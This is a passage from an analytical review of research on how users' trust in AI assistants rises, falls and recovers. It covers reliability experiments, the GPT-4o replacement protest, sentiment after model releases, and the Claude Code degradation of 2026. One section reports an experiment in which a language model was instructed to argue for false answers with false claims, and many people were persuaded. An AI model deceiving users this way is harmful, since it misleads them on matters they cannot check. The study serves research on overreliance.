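In the first block, people who started with the 50 per cent aid trusted it more than people who started with the 70 per cent aid trusted theirs. If a poor start caused the lasting distrust, the 50 per cent group should have trusted its aid less from the outset. The researchers recruited the 70 per cent group separately, so the groups may also have differed in other ways.

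The same laboratory has since run the 50-to-100 and 100-to-50 conditions twice more. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) asked people for their own answer before showing them the aid's, and again gave no feedback. Holland and Neyedli added feedback after every trial.

| Experiment | Feedback | Trust as the aid improved | Trust as the aid got worse | Did the group that started with a perfect aid trust it more overall? |
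|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues, 98 people | No | Fell | Fell, after a delay | No significant difference |
| Holland and colleagues, 80 people | No | No significant change | No significant change | No |
| Holland and Neyedli, 80 people | Yes | No significant change | No significant change | Yes |

Trust did not rise in any of the three experiments as the aid went from guessing to perfect. But the decline in trust appeared in only one experiment. The lasting advantage of a good start also appeared in only one, the experiment with feedback, where people could see how good the aid was at the start. This gives the anchoring claim some support.

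Behaviour followed the aid's reliability more closely than reported trust did. Holland and colleagues recorded how often people switched to the aid's answer when it differed from their own. Switching tended to increase in the group whose aid improved and to decrease in the other group. The difference between the two trends was significant, but neither trend was significant by itself. People may therefore follow a system more often as it improves without reporting more trust in it.

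*The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a December 2025 dissertation from Eindhoven University of Technology, describes early experience as an anchor for behaviour. It combines laboratory studies of repeated legal decisions, a delivery-planning task with four sessions over two weeks, and interviews with logistics professionals who had used an AI planning tool for several years. Some early experiences kept people from adjusting their reliance to the system's performance, but the resulting overreliance or underreliance was temporary. People also became more tolerant of errors as they grew familiar with a system, although according to the dissertation this tolerance is not always appropriate.

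Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, also spread their experiment over several days. They analysed data from 201 people who completed three sessions in a week. In each session, participants searched a website for two homes that met a list of requirements, and they could ask an AI system for a suggestion. They could check any suggestion against the listing to see whether it was right. The system gave either good or bad advice throughout a session, and the researchers assigned each person to one of the eight possible sequences of good and bad sessions.

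People whose only good session came first reported higher average trust over the week than people whose only good session came last. Tolmeijer and colleagues take this as evidence that first impressions matter. But they averaged the ratings from all three sessions, and a good first session can raise all three ratings, while a good last session can raise only one. A user who weighs every session equally would therefore produce the same result. The table shows such a user, who starts with a belief of 0.5 that counts as much as two outputs, and then sees two outputs per session.

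| Advice in the three sessions | Belief after session 1 | After session 2 | After session 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, bad, bad | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Bad, good, bad | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Bad, bad, good | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

This user ends the week with the same belief in all three cases, but the averages differ by a factor of two. For people with two good sessions, the same calculation predicts averages ranging from 0.46 if the bad session comes first to 0.74 if it comes last. Tolmeijer and colleagues found no significant differences among those groups, so their results do not show that the first session carried extra weight.

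### Whether an early or a late error does more harm

If first impressions dominate, an error at the start should reduce trust more than the same error at the end. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, found something closer to the opposite. They showed 364 people 14 images that an AI had classified, either as possible security threats for the military or as possibly harmful to children on social media. For most participants, the AI made one mistake, flagging something harmless. The mistake was either severe or mild, and came first, last or at a random point. A control group saw no mistakes. Everyone rated their trust in the AI once, after the last image.

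Trust was lowest when a severe mistake came last, at 2.72 out of 5, compared with 3.35 when a mild mistake came last. Participants often forgave early mistakes, especially in the social media setting, where one wrote that the AI had gone from a bad tool to a surprisingly good one. Comments about severe mistakes were harsher, and one participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

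Freel and colleagues found significant differences between individual conditions only in the military setting. When they left out the people who had seen no mistakes, the effects of timing and severity were barely significant (p = 0.047 and 0.043), and the evidence that a late mistake is worse when it is severe was not significant (p = 0.08).

The timing of a mistake should matter only to a learner who discounts old evidence. With the multiplier of 0.9 used earlier, a mistake on the first of 14 images counts for only a quarter as much by the end as a mistake on the last. Discounting therefore explains why late mistakes can hurt trust more, but not why a late mild mistake did no visible harm. To explain that, a model would need to include how bad the consequences of an error could be. This fits Lee and See's definition of trust, but any formula that counts only right and wrong answers leaves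 it out.

Smaller pieces of evidence conflict on whether early or late errors do more damage. In a student study that the Berlin University Alliance published, people rated an AI as more trustworthy when its error came early than when it came late, but timing made no significant difference to how far they followed its advice. Freel and colleagues cite one robot experiment in which failures at the end did the most damage and another in which severe errors at the start did. Users' control over the output may also matter. In *When Algorithms Err* (2023), the timing of an error stopped having a significant effect when users had more say in how to use the algorithm's predictions.

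The timing of trust measurements may explain part of the disagreement. When users rate their trust right after the last output, a late error is still fresh in their minds. Users who met an early error have since seen the system do well, so their ratings partly reflect how far their trust has recovered.

### Whether lost trust returns

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) directly tested whether trust recovers, by having a system fail briefly and then return to normal. Participants saw 60 invented questions, each with an AI's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then found out whether they were right. For the control group, the AI's confidence was a useful guide throughout. For another group, the AI answered questions 11 to 15 wrongly but with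 high confidence.

After those five answers, people bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group. They also judged fewer answers correctly (78 per cent, compared with 89 per cent) and earned less per question (4.0 cents, compared with 5.2). Five right answers given with low confidence reduced bets by less, but earnings still fell to 4.2 cents per question.

Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confidently wrong answers.

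| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 | Later earnings per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% | 2.9¢ |

The damage to people's bets levelled off at about five wrong answers. After question 40, people who had seen five wrong answers judged the AI almost as accurately as the control group did, but their bets had not recovered because they still lacked the confidence to act on those judgements.

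The bets are an imperfect measure of trust. Participants bet on their own judgement, so someone who was sure the AI was wrong could also bet 10 cents. A low bet shows that a person is unsure whether the AI is right, which is related to distrust but not the same.

Some lasting caution was also reasonable. Outside the bad run, every answer with a stated confidence above 55 per cent was right. By the end, a typical participant in the five-answer group had seen about 14 right answers and 5 wrong ones with a confidence of 70 per cent or more, an error rate of about a quarter. The control group had seen no wrong answers at that confidence. Just after the bad run, the five-answer group's error rate had been about two thirds. An unbiased learner should have bet more as that rate fell, but average bets stayed flat. The flat bets are better evidence for slow recovery than the gap between the groups,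 though they cover only 45 questions in a session of about seven minutes.

Failures can also damage trust beyond the task in which they occur. When Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia with mathematics and made the AI confidently wrong on only one of them, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type and by 0.53 cents on the other. Errors can also lower trust in people who work with an AI. In *Implications of AI Involvement for Trust in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), participants took advice from a human expert who worked with an AI assistant, and errors in the advice lowered their opinion of the expert's competence.

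Other experiments show faster recovery. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that people who had one bad session and then two good ones trusted the system more after each good session. Reliance could return even after two bad sessions. In the second bad session, at most 7 per cent of the people who opened the system's suggestion submitted it. In the third session, when the advice was good, 67 to 73 per cent did, compared with 84 to 89 per cent of those who had received good advice all week. Participants could check each suggestion before submitting it, so they could act on good advice without first trusting the system.

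They also had to keep opening the suggestions. Among people who received bad advice in every session, the share who opened the suggestion fell from 54 per cent in the first task to 29 per cent in the last. If the system had then improved, most of them would not have known. Too little trust can therefore last longer than too much, because a user who has given up on a system sees no new evidence, while one who trusts it too much keeps using it and running into its failures. Early failures may do much of their lasting harm by driving users off before the system improves, even if those who stay judge it fairly. Experiments that require people to look at every output cannot detect this effect.

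*The Impact of Developer Reputation and Expertise on Dynamic Development of Trust* comes closer to studying a product update. In its first experiment, novices used an algorithmic trading system that made errors and then received an update. Their trust fell after the errors and recovered once the system had been updated and performed better. In the second experiment, people with knowledge of finance used a system whose errors persisted, and their trust was more stable. The comparison does not show whether experts forgive errors more or less than novices, because only the novices' system improved. Expertise could plausibly matter, since prior knowledge can affect people's confidence in detecting a system's errors, as Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) note in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*.

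The novices also heard about an update at the same time as their results improved, so either the news of a fix or the better results could have restored their trust. To separate the two, a study would need one group that hears about an update but keeps the same system, and another that gets a better system without being told.

Evidence that words alone can repair trust is less consistent than evidence that performance can. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) attributes the mixed results partly to differences in people's motivation and cognitive abilities, and partly to uncontrolled details of the experiments, such as workload, how often the system attempts a repair, and when researchers measure trust. The seriousness of the failure may matter too. Freel and colleagues cite a study of social robots in which repair attempts, including explanations,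 were largely ineffective after errors with serious consequences.

An apology gives the programmer no information about whether the next suggestion will work, but an explanation might if it identifies a fault that the provider has since fixed. She then has a reason to give less weight to the failures that the fault caused. She still needs to see working code to know whether the explanation was true.

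## The view that trust depends on expectations and on what users have invested

In both views so far, trust depends on a system's successes and failures, and the views differ over how much each outcome counts. According to a third view, users judge those outcomes against what they expected, and they also care about things other than accuracy. A provider can therefore lose experienced users' trust even by releasing a more reliable model, if the new model breaks their routines, answers in a way they dislike, or replaces the old one without their agreement.

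### How expectations change the effect of the same performance

Suppose two programmers each see 20 suggestions from the same assistant, and 15 of them work. One expected 90 per cent to work and the other 50 per cent, and each gives that expectation the weight of 10 outputs. Under the Beta-Bernoulli rule, the optimist's belief falls from 0.90 to 0.80, while the pessimist's rises from 0.50 to 0.67. So the learning view already allows the same performance to lower one person's trust and raise another's. But under that view the optimist's trust never falls below the pessimist's, and further outputs only bring the two closer together.

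The expectation view adds an effect of disappointment. One simple way to write it is:

trust = belief + k × (observed success rate − expected success rate)

Here k is how strongly a disappointment or a pleasant surprise affects the user. If k is 0.5, the optimist's trust is 0.73 and the pessimist's is 0.79. The optimist still rates the assistant's accuracy higher than the pessimist does, but trusts it less. With these illustrative weights, the order reverses once they have seen more than ten outputs.

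There is good evidence that expectations affect trust, but less evidence that disappointment has a separate effect. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites a 2020 review in which trust in virtual assistants and in AI embedded in other products started high and fell with use, possibly because people had expected too much. The review predates ChatGPT. The Beta-Bernoulli rule also predicts that trust will fall when people's expectations are too high, even if disappointment has no separate effect.

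Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations*, asked people online to detect deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated fakes. Some participants saw an AI's advice while deciding, and others saw it only after first making their own judgement. The advice improved detection, but its timing made no difference. The researchers used computational modelling to study how trust changed during the task. They found that trust affected participants' willingness to agree with the AI and depended on how capable they expected the AI to be.

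Under this mechanism, a participant starts with some idea of the AI's ability, which affects whether she goes along with its verdict. She revises that idea as the task continues, and the revised idea affects her later decisions. A user who follows the Beta-Bernoulli rule would do the same, with the prior mean as her starting expectation, so the finding is compatible with both views.

Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, showed 295 people 80 faces, half of them real and half synthetic, with guidance that supposedly came from either humans or an AI. The guidance was right only half the time. People with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling the faces apart when they thought the guidance came from an AI, but not when they thought it came from humans. The likely reason is that they gave the AI's guidance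 more weight. If so, high expectations increased reliance, as a prior belief would, and there was no sign that disappointment reversed this.

### What users lose when a provider replaces a model

This view is more convincing when users have spent months with a system. Suppose the programmer has written two pages of instructions that stop her assistant from making its usual mistakes. If a new model makes different mistakes, her results may get worse even though the model does better on average. She also no longer knows which suggestions to check. A compatible update would avoid much of this by making no new mistakes.

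Lee and See define trust in terms of whether a system will help a person reach their goals. A system's manner is therefore relevant to trust when it is part of what the user wants. Someone who talks to a chatbot for comfort can reasonably trust a curt model less for that purpose, even if it gets more facts right.

Losing control mainly affects trust in the provider. If a company removes a model overnight, the programmer may still trust the new one to write good code but stop trusting the company to keep her tools available. She may also resist the change simply because someone imposed it, a response psychologists call *reactance*.

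### The protest over GPT-4o

The best-documented case of such a loss is OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) gives the main dates. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, then restored the old model after users protested. In late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February.

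Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag #keep4o on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two coders read all the posts and found relational attachment, such as treating GPT-4o as a companion, in 402 of them. They found practical reliance on the model, or instrumental dependency, in 192. Both appeared in 93 posts.

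Users with practical complaints said the removal of GPT-4o had wasted the work they had put into learning its quirks, developing ways of prompting it and building processes around its outputs. One person who used it as a partner in a creative business called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". Others objected to GPT-5's manner, including one who wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." Some paying customers treated the choice of model as a right, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

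The figure of 192 overstates the evidence about lost skill, because only 55 posts were coded for productivity and automation. Most of the others probably came from the 143 posts coded for "personal relevance", which covers feeling respected, validated and understood, and is therefore closer to attachment than to a disrupted workflow.

To examine the role of lost choice, Lai used word lists to find posts that framed the protest in terms of rights and consent. Such posts made up 14.9 per cent of the 1,410 posts with little or no language about lost choice, 14.6 per cent of the 41 that mentioned it explicitly, and 51.6 per cent of the 31 that used coercive words such as "forced" or "imposed". Language of grief and friendship showed no similar rise.

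Lai treats this result as suggestive because it depends on 31 posts. Those posts may also come from only a few people, since the ten most active of the 381 accounts wrote 28 per cent of the collection. The two measures also partly overlap in meaning, because a person who writes that a company "forced" a change on them is already close to complaining about rights.

The amount of attachment researchers find also depends on whose posts they read. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) analysed 150 posts from the first two days and found attachment in 38 per cent of those in English and 78 per cent of those in Japanese. Naito attributes the gap to culture, but the search terms and platforms may have picked out different kinds of users in each language.

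Wu's later study of the same movement covers 61,846 original posts by 6,270 accounts, from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, classified them. Of the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. A post could count towards two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support and continuity of the relationship | 36.7% |
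| Interaction style and quality of responses | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and the legitimacy of the decision | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personalised support and a history of working together | 11.4% |

The last reason comes closest to learned routines, and it was the least common of the six. Manner and control came up far more often. The ranking is provisional, because Wu had checked the coding of reasons against only one human coder, on 200 posts, and had not yet checked the other classifications this way. The top category also combines trust with comfort and affection, so it does not show how many people meant trust in Lee and See's sense.

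Protesters also wanted more than the old model back. Of the 27,560 posts that made a demand, 46 per cent called for OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and 42 per cent asked for access to GPT-4o. Posting peaked around the model's retirement in February 2026, which OpenAI had announced about two weeks ahead, rather than around the abrupt change in August 2025. A lack of warning therefore cannot fully explain the protest, though protesters had had six months to organise by February.

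People who post under #keep4o have chosen to join a campaign to keep the model, so their posts show why some users objected but not how common those objections were among ChatGPT's users. The posts also reveal little about whether people kept relying on ChatGPT. Only 2.3 per cent of the posts Wu classified were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another service, and Lai found few accounts of people leaving. Some protesters may have continued to use ChatGPT every day while condemning OpenAI.

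### Sentiment before and after new releases

For *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums between October 2022 and December 2025. They used language models to identify the AI systems mentioned in each post and classify its author's attitude as positive, negative or neutral. They then compared posts about a provider's models before and after each release, using 46 days on either side for OpenAI and other periods for its competitors.

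| Release | Change in share of positive posts (points) | Change in share of negative posts (points) | Topics that became more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −1.8 | +1.6 | Features that OpenAI had shown but not yet made available |
| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 | Errors, downtime and failed access |
| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 | Coding and automation |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 | Removed features, forced upgrades and worse performance |
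| GPT-5.1 | +3.1 | −4.3 | Narrower complaints about the product |

The reaction to GPT-5 fits the view that users object to losing what they have invested. Users posted about losing a familiar companion and about writing and coding workflows that no longer worked. Sentiment partly recovered after OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, more because complaints about GPT-5 subsided than because people were enthusiastic. The size of the recovery is uncertain because the comparison period for GPT-5.1 began in late September, around the time of the dispute over switching models mid-conversation. That timing may have made the improvement look larger.

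Two other releases are harder to explain with this view. After GPT-4o came out in 2024, complaints about a gap between expectations and reality rose by 19.4 percentage points, the largest rise of any topic in the data. Many users asked why they did not yet have the real-time voice features OpenAI had demonstrated. Yet overall sentiment did not change significantly, so people could apparently be disappointed about missing features without turning against the system.

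The largest fall in sentiment followed the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose provider few people on these forums had discussed before. Posts rose from 119 in the 25 days before the release to 2,253 in the 25 days after. Most people complaining probably had no long-standing routines or attachment to lose. They were trying to use a service that kept failing, and either of the other two views can explain their complaints.

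Sentiment towards OpenAI's and Anthropic's models moved in opposite directions. Between late 2022 and late 2025, the share of posts about OpenAI's models that were negative rose from 27 to 46 per cent, with no clear trend in positive posts. Between late 2023 and late 2025, the negative share for Anthropic's models fell from 49 to 27 per cent, and the positive share rose from roughly 20 to 35 per cent. Both companies released more capable models over these years, so rising capability alone does not explain the difference.

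Rising expectations of ChatGPT might explain part of it, but so might changes in who was posting, because the study did not follow the same users over time. Rahimzadeh and colleagues checked whether Anthropic's better trend came from favourable posts in forums devoted to Claude, but those forums were more negative about Anthropic's models than other forums were (36.7 per cent of posts, compared with 28.7 per cent).

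Sentiment is also a poor measure of trust. A programmer's post complaining about a usage limit is negative, but she may want more access because she trusts the assistant's code. Another user may enjoy a chatbot's company and still check every fact it gives.

### Whether the newer models were less empathetic

Many protesters said that the models after GPT-4o had lost their empathy. If they were right, they had noticed a real decline, and the learning view could explain much of their reaction. Otherwise, expectations and attachment would have to explain more of it.

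To test the claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) wrote the user's side of 14 emotionally difficult conversations, each with ten messages, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. They ran every conversation five times with each of three OpenAI models, which produced 2,100 responses. An AI judge scored each response from 1 to 10 on six measures.

| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
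|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The models did not differ significantly in empathy (p = 0.115), but they did in recognising crises and avoiding unsafe advice. In one conversation, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm was in acute distress. GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis dropped to 3.6 in the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. When the user described panic attacks, however, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

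Keeman and Keeman's data do not establish their conclusion that users mistook a change in how the models handled risk for a loss of empathy. They tested GPT-5-mini through OpenAI's programming interface, whereas the protesters of August 2025 had been using GPT-5 in ChatGPT. A product of the first author's own company scored the responses, and no human rated them. The average empathy scores were all close to 9 out of 10, leaving little room for a difference to show. People who missed GPT-4o's warmth may also have meant its humour or its turns of phrase, which a score for emotional attunement might not capture.

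Keeman and Keeman also suggest that GPT-4o might have felt warmer because people may remember a few unusually moving replies better than a steady run of good ones. Its empathy scores varied more than GPT-5-mini's. But o4-mini's scores varied even more, and no comparable movement formed around it. They reply that few ordinary users talked to o4-mini, which is plausible, but they did not ask any users what they remembered.

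### Observations that would separate the three views

The existing studies of GPT-4o cannot distinguish between the views, because its replacement changed the model's reliability, its manner and its users' choices at the same time. An experiment could change these one at a time.

| Comparison | If users learn reliability from experience | If failures and early experience weigh more | If expectations and investment matter |
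|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups hear different claims about a system's reliability, then see the same outputs | The group that heard the higher claim trusts it more at first, and the gap closes | The gap may close slowly, and early failures have lasting effects | The group that heard the higher claim can end up trusting it less |
| A new model is right and wrong on the same tasks as the old one but has a different manner | Trust stays the same | Trust stays the same | Trust falls among people who valued the old manner |
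| Some users choose a new model and others have to accept it, with the same outputs | Both groups trust it equally | Both groups trust it equally | Those who had no choice trust it less |

The third comparison could be biased, because people who choose a model may already like it more. Researchers could avoid this by randomly assigning people either to receive a new model or to choose between two that differ only in name. They should also ask about trust in the model and trust in the provider separately, because a forced change might damage only trust in the provider.

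A blind test would help to explain the reaction to GPT-5. Researchers could show long-time GPT-4o users replies from both models, with and without the models' names. If users preferred GPT-4o's replies only when they could see its name, they would be responding to the model's identity and their history with it. A preference that remained without the names would reflect a real difference in the replies, even if both models had scored the same for empathy.

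Live products are poorly suited to long tests of this kind. Naito stopped at 48 hours because OpenAI kept adjusting GPT-5 without documenting the changes, so a shift in attitudes over several weeks might have come from the users or from the model. Researchers can avoid this by running a fixed version of a model themselves, but their participants would need to use it for months before they had routines or an attachment to lose.

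## Whether users notice that a system has improved or declined

A change in a system can affect users' trust only if they notice some sign of it. Outcome feedback is the most informative sign, but users often have to rely on weaker ones, such as an answer that contradicts something they know, a reply that seems vaguer than usual, or a stranger's complaint online. These weaker signs can appear when the system has not changed, and a real change may not produce any of them.

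### Advice with and without the correct answers

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026), Cameron Jones and colleagues tested how much outcome feedback matters. In each of their four experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

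The adviser was usually a language model. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how many participants switched to its answer.

| Experiment | Correct answers shown after each conversation? | Switched after an adviser that had always been right | After one right half the time | After one that had always been wrong |
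|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4, language model (386 adults in all) | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

The figures for Experiment 3 come from the 203 students who had conversations, not those who saw only a one-line hint. Without feedback, more people followed the adviser that had always been wrong than the one that had always been right, but the 10-percentage-point difference was not statistically significant. Experiment 3 gives the firmest evidence that feedback matters because the researchers assigned feedback at random, whereas Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times with different students.

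The percentages in Experiment 3 are lower because participants were more confident in their own answers beforehand. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had been unsure about, with average confidence just over 20 per cent. In Experiment 3, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 per cent on average, so the adviser had to persuade them to give up a correct answer.

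People's confidence in their own answers also affected whether they could tell good advice from bad. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that when listeners were 50 per cent confident, a model arguing for the truth was only about 1 percentage point more persuasive than one arguing for a falsehood. At 90 per cent confidence, the gap was about 17 points. People were therefore best at recognising bad advice on questions where they felt least need of advice. Yet 45 per cent of the answers they gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong.

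Some participants seem to have noticed errors without relying on the adviser any less. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, people who received no feedback and disagreed with the adviser accepted its answer 81 per cent of the time when it was right and 48 per cent when it was wrong. This resistance to errors did not carry over to the fifth conversation. In Experiment 1, students who had seen the adviser fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61 per cent still took its advice on the next question.

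Experiment 4 compared a language model with other participants acting as advisers. Listeners ended up agreeing with the model 83 per cent of the time and with the human advisers 65 per cent of the time. A good record also helped the model much more than it helped the human advisers. One possible reason is that the human advisers often explained correct answers badly. When arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations, compared with about 5 per cent for the model. The comparison therefore reflects the quality of the arguments as well as any general preference for AI.

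The conversations were short, and the adviser's accuracy stayed the same throughout the first four. The students in Experiment 1 spent an average of 1.2 minutes on each conversation, and nobody earned money for correct answers. The researchers also balanced the questions so that participants had been wrong about half of them and disagreed with the adviser on half, which made it harder to judge the adviser by how often it contradicted them. Someone who uses an assistant for months has many more chances to catch its mistakes on a familiar subject.

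The adviser also argued deliberately for a false answer, whereas an ordinary assistant makes mistakes while trying to help, which may be easier or harder to spot. The findings apply best to advice that users cannot check, such as a medical or historical claim. They apply less to programming, where users get some feedback by running the code.

### A fall in quality during use

People start to adapt when an AI's quality falls far enough. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) reanalysed a chess experiment in which 100 people each completed 30 trials. In each trial, they answered alone, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. For one group, the AI's accuracy dropped from 80 to 20 per cent after trial 20.

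In the ten trials before the drop, 69.6 per cent of that group's final answers were right. This fell to 20.8 per cent in the next five trials, about what they would have scored by accepting every suggestion, and rose to 32.8 per cent in the last five. People's unaided answers hardly changed, so the loss came from the advice. Of the 48 participants whose earlier scores were high enough for the comparison, only 4 had regained 90 per cent of their former performance by the end. Some of the others may have noticed the decline but not known which move to play.

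Smaller faults can have even less effect. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that continuously estimates how far users trust it and how far they should. Fifteen people used it for tasks in hiring, finance or law, over 144 recorded steps. A hidden observer introduced flaws into some responses and lowered the system's trustworthiness score, which participants could see on screen.

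The estimate of the user's trust did not change after 16 of the 25 times the system got worse. It rose slightly on average in one group, finance users without relevant experience. When users appeared to trust the system too much, it displayed a warning to check the output carefully. The trust estimate did not change on 21 of the 26 occasions when this warning appeared alone.

These results do not show that the participants missed the flaws. Of the behavioural and self-reported evidence in the trust estimate, about 85 per cent came from whether they accepted or rejected a response and only 15 per cent from their ratings. Someone who noticed a minor fault but accepted the answer anyway might therefore appear not to have reacted. The observer also chose the severity of each flaw by judgement and did not measure how much worse the answer had become. Ding and colleagues present the study as a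 test of their software and do not generalise to users.

A system's answers may also read much the same after it has declined. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tracked GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, through 30 conversations of 100 turns each. Its accuracy fell from 61 per cent in the first five turns to 8 per cent in the last twenty. Over the same period, a measure of its stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98, and its coherence score fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. A user who judged the model by the coherence of its replies would have had little reason to suspect how far its accuracy had fallen.

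### How many checked tasks one user needs

Even with perfect feedback, one person may not have enough evidence to detect a moderate decline. Suppose the programmer records whether each suggestion works, and compares her success rate before and after a certain date. She wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change and accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The number of tasks she needs in each period is approximately:

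tasks = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the assistant's reliability before and after the change. The constant 7.85, the square of 1.96 + 0.84, comes from the chosen error rates. For a fall from 90 to 80 per cent, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 196 tasks before the change and 196 after it.

| Change in reliability | Checked tasks needed in each period | Time to collect the second set at 25 a week |
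|---|---|---|
| 90% to 60% | About 29 | Just over 1 week |
| 90% to 80% | About 196 | 8 weeks |
| 90% to 87% | About 1,770 | 16 months |
| 90% to 95% | About 430 | 17 weeks |

By the same formula, the chess players had a fair chance of noticing the change, because detecting a fall from 80 to 20 per cent takes only about seven trials before it and seven after.

Improvements become harder to detect as a system gets better. Detecting a fall in the error rate from 20 to 10 per cent takes about 196 tasks before the change and as many after it, but detecting a fall from 2 to 1 per cent takes about 2,300 each time. Users of a very reliable assistant may therefore not notice a large proportional improvement.

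A long record from before the change makes a decline easier to detect. If the programmer already knew that the old reliability was exactly 90 per cent, she would need only about 86 new tasks to detect a fall to 80. The calculation also assumes that her tasks stay equally difficult and that she knows when the change might have happened. If she keeps looking for a decline, she will eventually find one by chance. With ten independent comparisons at the 5 per cent level, she has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

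Users can still reasonably lower their estimates a little after each failure, long before a formal test would be conclusive. But the calculation shows that a single user who complains to the provider is likely to have only weak evidence of a real change. A provider that pooled 20 checked tasks from each of 1,000 users would have more than enough evidence, as long as the users reported successes as well as failures.

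### The Claude Code faults of March and April 2026

In early March 2026, users of Claude Code began complaining that it had got worse. On 23 April, Anthropic published an investigation that traced the complaints to three changes.

| Change | In force | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The default level of reasoning went from high to medium, to shorten long waits | 4 March to 7 April | Users said it seemed less intelligent |
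| A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for more than an hour | 26 March to 10 April | It became forgetful and repetitive, and made odd choices of tools |
| A new instruction limited final replies to 100 words, and text between actions to 25 | 16 to 20 April | The quality of its code fell |

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic had explained the first change inside the product, but most users kept the new default even after the company added notices about how to change it. The second was a bug that the company itself took more than a week to trace.

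Anthropic writes that the reports were at first "challenging to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback". Neither staff use nor internal tests initially reproduced the problems. Some staff were using different builds from the public one, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. The third change had passed several weeks of testing. One test showed a 3 per cent drop for both models examined, but only after Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider range of tests.

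That figure covers only the instruction about length, on one test, so it does not measure the whole episode, but it shows how small a measurable fault can be. If it means three percentage points, a programmer starting from a 90 per cent success rate would need to check about 1,770 tasks in each period to detect the drop. The instruction was in force for four days. The longest-lasting change covered 24 working days, or 120 tasks at five a day, which is still too few to establish a fall from 90 to 80 per cent.

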